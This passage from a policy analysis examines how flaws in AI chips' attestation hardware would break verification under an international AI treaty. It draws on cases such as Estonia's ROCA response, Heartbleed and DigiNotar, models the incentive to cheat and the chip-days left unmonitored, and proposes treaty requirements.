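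A state that finds a common flaw also has good reason to keep quiet. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of this choice. Let the value of keeping the agreement be 1, *W* the value of winning an AI race, *d* the chance that a race ends in disaster for everyone, and *p* the chance that whoever cheats first goes on to win. Cheating does not pay as long as

*W*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1

With their example values of *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, *p* has to stay below 0.74. They argue that fast detection keeps *p* near one half. A secret flaw raises *p* because the other side keeps trusting false reports and doesn't try to catch up. But the limit depends heavily on these guessed values. With *W* = 2, it drops to 0.56, so even a modest head start would make cheating attractive.

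Harack and colleagues propose large public rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. Baker and colleagues note that chip and software companies seldom pay more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. No reward is likely to persuade a state to give up a flaw it wants to use. But rewards could still motivate the independent researchers who found most of the flaws in the table, and once they report a flaw, a state can no longer keep it to itself.

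### Who can approve an update

Estonia's engineers chose a new algorithm and had an update out in 56 days. Under a treaty between rivals, each side would want to examine an update before it was installed, in case it contained a hidden function. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. An urgent repair would be a good place to hide a similar weakness, because reviewers would have little time to look for it.

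Reviewing a patch also reveals the flaw, much as the ROCA detection tool did, so a rival asked to approve one would learn how to attack every chip that had not yet received it. To limit this risk, the parties should stop relying on the affected reports before they circulate the patch. Software makers on the web usually used the opposite order, releasing the fix first and blocking later.

If every major state had a veto over firmware updates, a state that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign any update, and everyone else's chips would lock down when their firmware expired. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the life of the current firmware. But if the current firmware is the flawed version, the extension prolongs the trust break. A group of states might also publicly agree to a new version and secretly sign an extension of the old one for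 their own data centres.

No party to a treaty would have the power that Google and Mozilla had over Symantec. Each could immediately stop believing the other's reports, but could not make the other side replace anything. Whoever issues the chips' licences would be the nearest equivalent to a browser maker. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposed that the manufacturer or a regulator renew such licences. That could work within one country, but between rivals it would let one country's company or regulator switch off the other's data centres.

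Even companies with strong central power accepted delays in the civilian cases. Microsoft delayed its DigiNotar update in the Netherlands, and a single court order led DigiCert to postpone every revocation. Treaty negotiators should expect similar requests for more time, and some of those requests will be sincere.

Repairs under a treaty would be easier in one respect, because a fairly small number of companies and agencies run most large AI data centres, whereas hundreds of thousands of people had to update their own Estonian cards. After Heartbleed, a few large networks were enough to change the worldwide figures. If data centre operators want the repair, or their government orders it, they could probably re-key much faster than the public did.

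### Nuclear equipment as a precedent

Arms control has long involved equipment that neither side fully trusts. The host must check that a device is safe and cannot carry off secrets (certification), and the inspecting side must check that it is genuine and unaltered (authentication). The two are hard to combine because whichever side handles the device last could have changed it.

Harack and colleagues report that American and Soviet technical teams worked together on nuclear verification mechanisms. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, engineers developed equipment that let the United States confirm that Soviet missiles leaving one plant were allowed under the treaty. The work began years before the signing. The verification protocol of the 1991 START treaty was about 500 pages long, and the treaty required both sides to broadcast data from missile tests without encryption.

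A trust break would make both sides repeat these checks, because the host has to certify the replacement device and the inspectors have to authenticate it. The parties could save months by approving a spare design in advance and storing sealed units. The spares would need guarding too, and Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals have reportedly turned out to be breakable.

The precedent fits a small monitoring device better than an AI chip. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can examine the tens of billions of transistors in a modern AI chip without destroying it, or prove that two such chips are identical. Simpler chips made with older methods are much easier to inspect. If a separate monitor turned out to be flawed, the parties could replace it without replacing the expensive AI chips, which is a strong argument for keeping the two separate. There would still be many monitors,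 and the most useful ones would have to tap very fast data links, which is hard to do.

### Seven requirements and their costs

The parties cannot block or repair keys they cannot find, so they need an inventory of the kind First Data lacked. It should list each chip's public key, its firmware version and the supplier of its cryptographic code. Military planners will object that the inventory shows a rival how many chips the country has and where to aim an attack. Harack and colleagues describe a partial remedy in which the host hands over a cryptographic commitment to the list, such as a hash, and reveals entries only when challenged. But in a trust break, the host would have to reveal many entries at once.

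Each chip should carry a second algorithm, as Estonia's cards did, but EUCLEAK suggests that a different author should write the spare. Aarne and Petrie suggest two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that have to agree on every output. They think this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip, which they consider tolerable. Reviewers would have twice as much to check, and an innocent fault could make the processors disagree and lock the device. A second algorithm also doesn't help if the attacker has the seed from which the chip computes all its keys.

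The agreement should include a suspended state, in which a chip keeps working but the other side disregards its reports until someone repairs the chip. Without one, the only choices are to accept doubtful reports or to shut down data centres that may be doing nothing wrong. A host could abuse suspension by publicising a flaw in its own chips to escape oversight for a few months. To deter this, suspension should automatically bring more inspections and closer monitoring of power use.

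To avoid the problem with DigiNotar's editable logs, verification records should be sent off-site as they are made. Harack and colleagues propose that monitoring equipment send the other side a continuous stream of cryptographic commitments, which reveal nothing by themselves but prevent the host from rewriting its records later. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to hold months of logs, but if those were the only copy, the host would still hold all the evidence. Streaming has limits too, since the timing of the commitments may show how busy a data centre is, and an already compromised chip could commit to false records from the start.

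Updates need to be rehearsed at full scale, which Estonia had not done. Firmware that expires every one to three months would make updates routine by forcing four to 12 a year. But every update interrupts work, needs signatures from rivals and gives an attacker another chance to insert malicious code. A sensible compromise might be frequent small updates plus a yearly exercise in which each side replaces the keys of one whole data centre.

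Each party should name an office that can suspend reliance on a group of chips within a day, without having to prove that anyone has abused them, so that it doesn't have to improvise as Dutch ministers did when they took over DigiNotar. A single international office could act faster for everyone, but major powers are unlikely to give it that authority. If either side can suspend alone, it may do so to put pressure on the other. The treaty could limit this by having each suspension lapse after, say, 30 days unless independent experts confirm the flaw.

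The last requirement is a set of deadlines, agreed before anyone knows whose chips will fail. They should start when there is good evidence of a flaw. RIA concluded after ROCA that the existing warning systems were designed for incidents with demonstrated harm and worked poorly for a weakness nobody was known to have used. A treaty could require the chip maker to tell all parties at the same time, which would remove its home government's advantage but would also inform every potential attacker. Even a well-meaning party may miss a deadline, as Let's Encrypt did, so the treaty should specify a response, such as extra inspections, that keeps a late repair from ending the agreement.

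### A hypothetical with one million chips

Suppose a host has declared one million identical AI chips, and the other side learns on day 0 that the chips' attestation keys are unsafe. It stops trusting reports from all the chips and accepts each chip again once that chip has a sound key. A chip-day is one day without trusted reports from one chip. The chips, dates and totals below are hypothetical, but the repair rates come from real cases.

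The Estonian rate is measured from the date of the researchers' letter to RIA. It is a share of the roughly 520,000 cards in electronic use, because declared AI chips would presumably all be in use. No repair was available for the first 56 days. About 8% of the cards had been repaired by day 64, 23% by day 68, 63% by day 100 and 95% by day 213, and the calculation assumes steady progress between those dates. For Heartbleed, owners of popular websites replaced 26.7% of the vulnerable certificates in three weeks. The calculation assumes a steady pace over those weeks and no replacements afterwards. The second assumption is pessimistic, but revocations levelled off in a similar way.

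| Day | Untrusted chips, Estonian rate | Total chip-days | Untrusted chips, Heartbleed rate | Total chip-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 1,000,000 | 21.0 million | 733,000 | 18.2 million |
| 56 | 1,000,000 | 56.0 million | 733,000 | 43.9 million |
| 68 | 769,000 | 67.1 million | 733,000 | 52.6 million |
| 100 | 371,000 | 85.3 million | 733,000 | 76.1 million |
| 213 | 50,000 | 109.1 million | 733,000 | 158.9 million |

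The Heartbleed rate gives the lower total until about day 123, because website owners could start immediately. After that it does much worse, because some owners never act. Estonia revoked the remaining certificates on day 214. The treaty equivalent would be to switch off the last 50,000 chips. At the Heartbleed rate, 733,000 chips would still be running without trusted reports on that day.

Just over half of the Estonian total comes from the 56 days before a repair existed. If the parties had a tested update ready on day 7 and then repaired chips at the same pace, the total would fall by 49 million to about 60 million. Preparing the repair in advance would therefore reduce the total more than getting the last owners to update sooner.

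For comparison, a secret training run on 10,000 chips for 100 days would use one million chip-days. A host could fit many such runs into any of these totals if the other side had no sensors, inspectors or informants as a backup.

The period before day 0 could be worse. With a million chips, a delay as long as Estonia's 210 days means 210 million chip-days during which the other side trusts reports it should doubt and has no reason to send extra inspectors.

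If only new silicon can fix the flaw, the totals are far higher. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a newly built-in security feature would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI work, including one to four years to change the designs. Under the shorter estimate, with no replacements in the first year and steady replacement after that, a million chips would accumulate about 860 million chip-days. At $30,000 each, the new chips would cost $30 billion.

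### How AI changes both ends of the timeline

Baker and colleagues expected AI to help find vulnerabilities and to make formal verification cheaper. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification, usually with a computer checking the proof. AI models have since become much better at both tasks.

Finding flaws faster helps if it happens before the chips ship. AI can cheaply do much of the close examination that evaluation laboratories may have lacked time for in cases like EUCLEAK. Once the chips are in use, however, whoever searches first has the advantage. A state with much better models than its rival could find a shared flaw early and keep it secret.

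Long embargoes also become harder to justify. Two groups independently found Foreshadow even without today's AI models. With many more searchers able to find such flaws, a chip maker that keeps one secret for four months has to assume that someone else will find it in that time.

Repairs should get faster too, especially in the stage before an update exists, which accounted for the largest share of the Estonian total. A machine-checked proof could also make it easier for a rival to consent to the update. Reviewers could run the proof checker on their own computers and confirm, for example, that the new code sends data only to the agreed destination, without trusting the people or the AI that wrote it. They would still have to agree on the specification and make sure the chip runs the code they checked.

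A proof can only show that a system meets its specification. Infineon's key generator would have produced weak keys even if it had carried out its design perfectly, because the design was flawed. EUCLEAK used an electromagnetic leak and TEE.fail used a memory interposer, and a proof about a program's logic normally leaves out such physical effects. Aarne and Petrie likewise consider firmware and logical chip designs suitable for checking after the fact, and physical defences much less so. AI could write a new version of the firmware overnight, but inspectors would still have to travel to the data centre to find out who had opened the machines.
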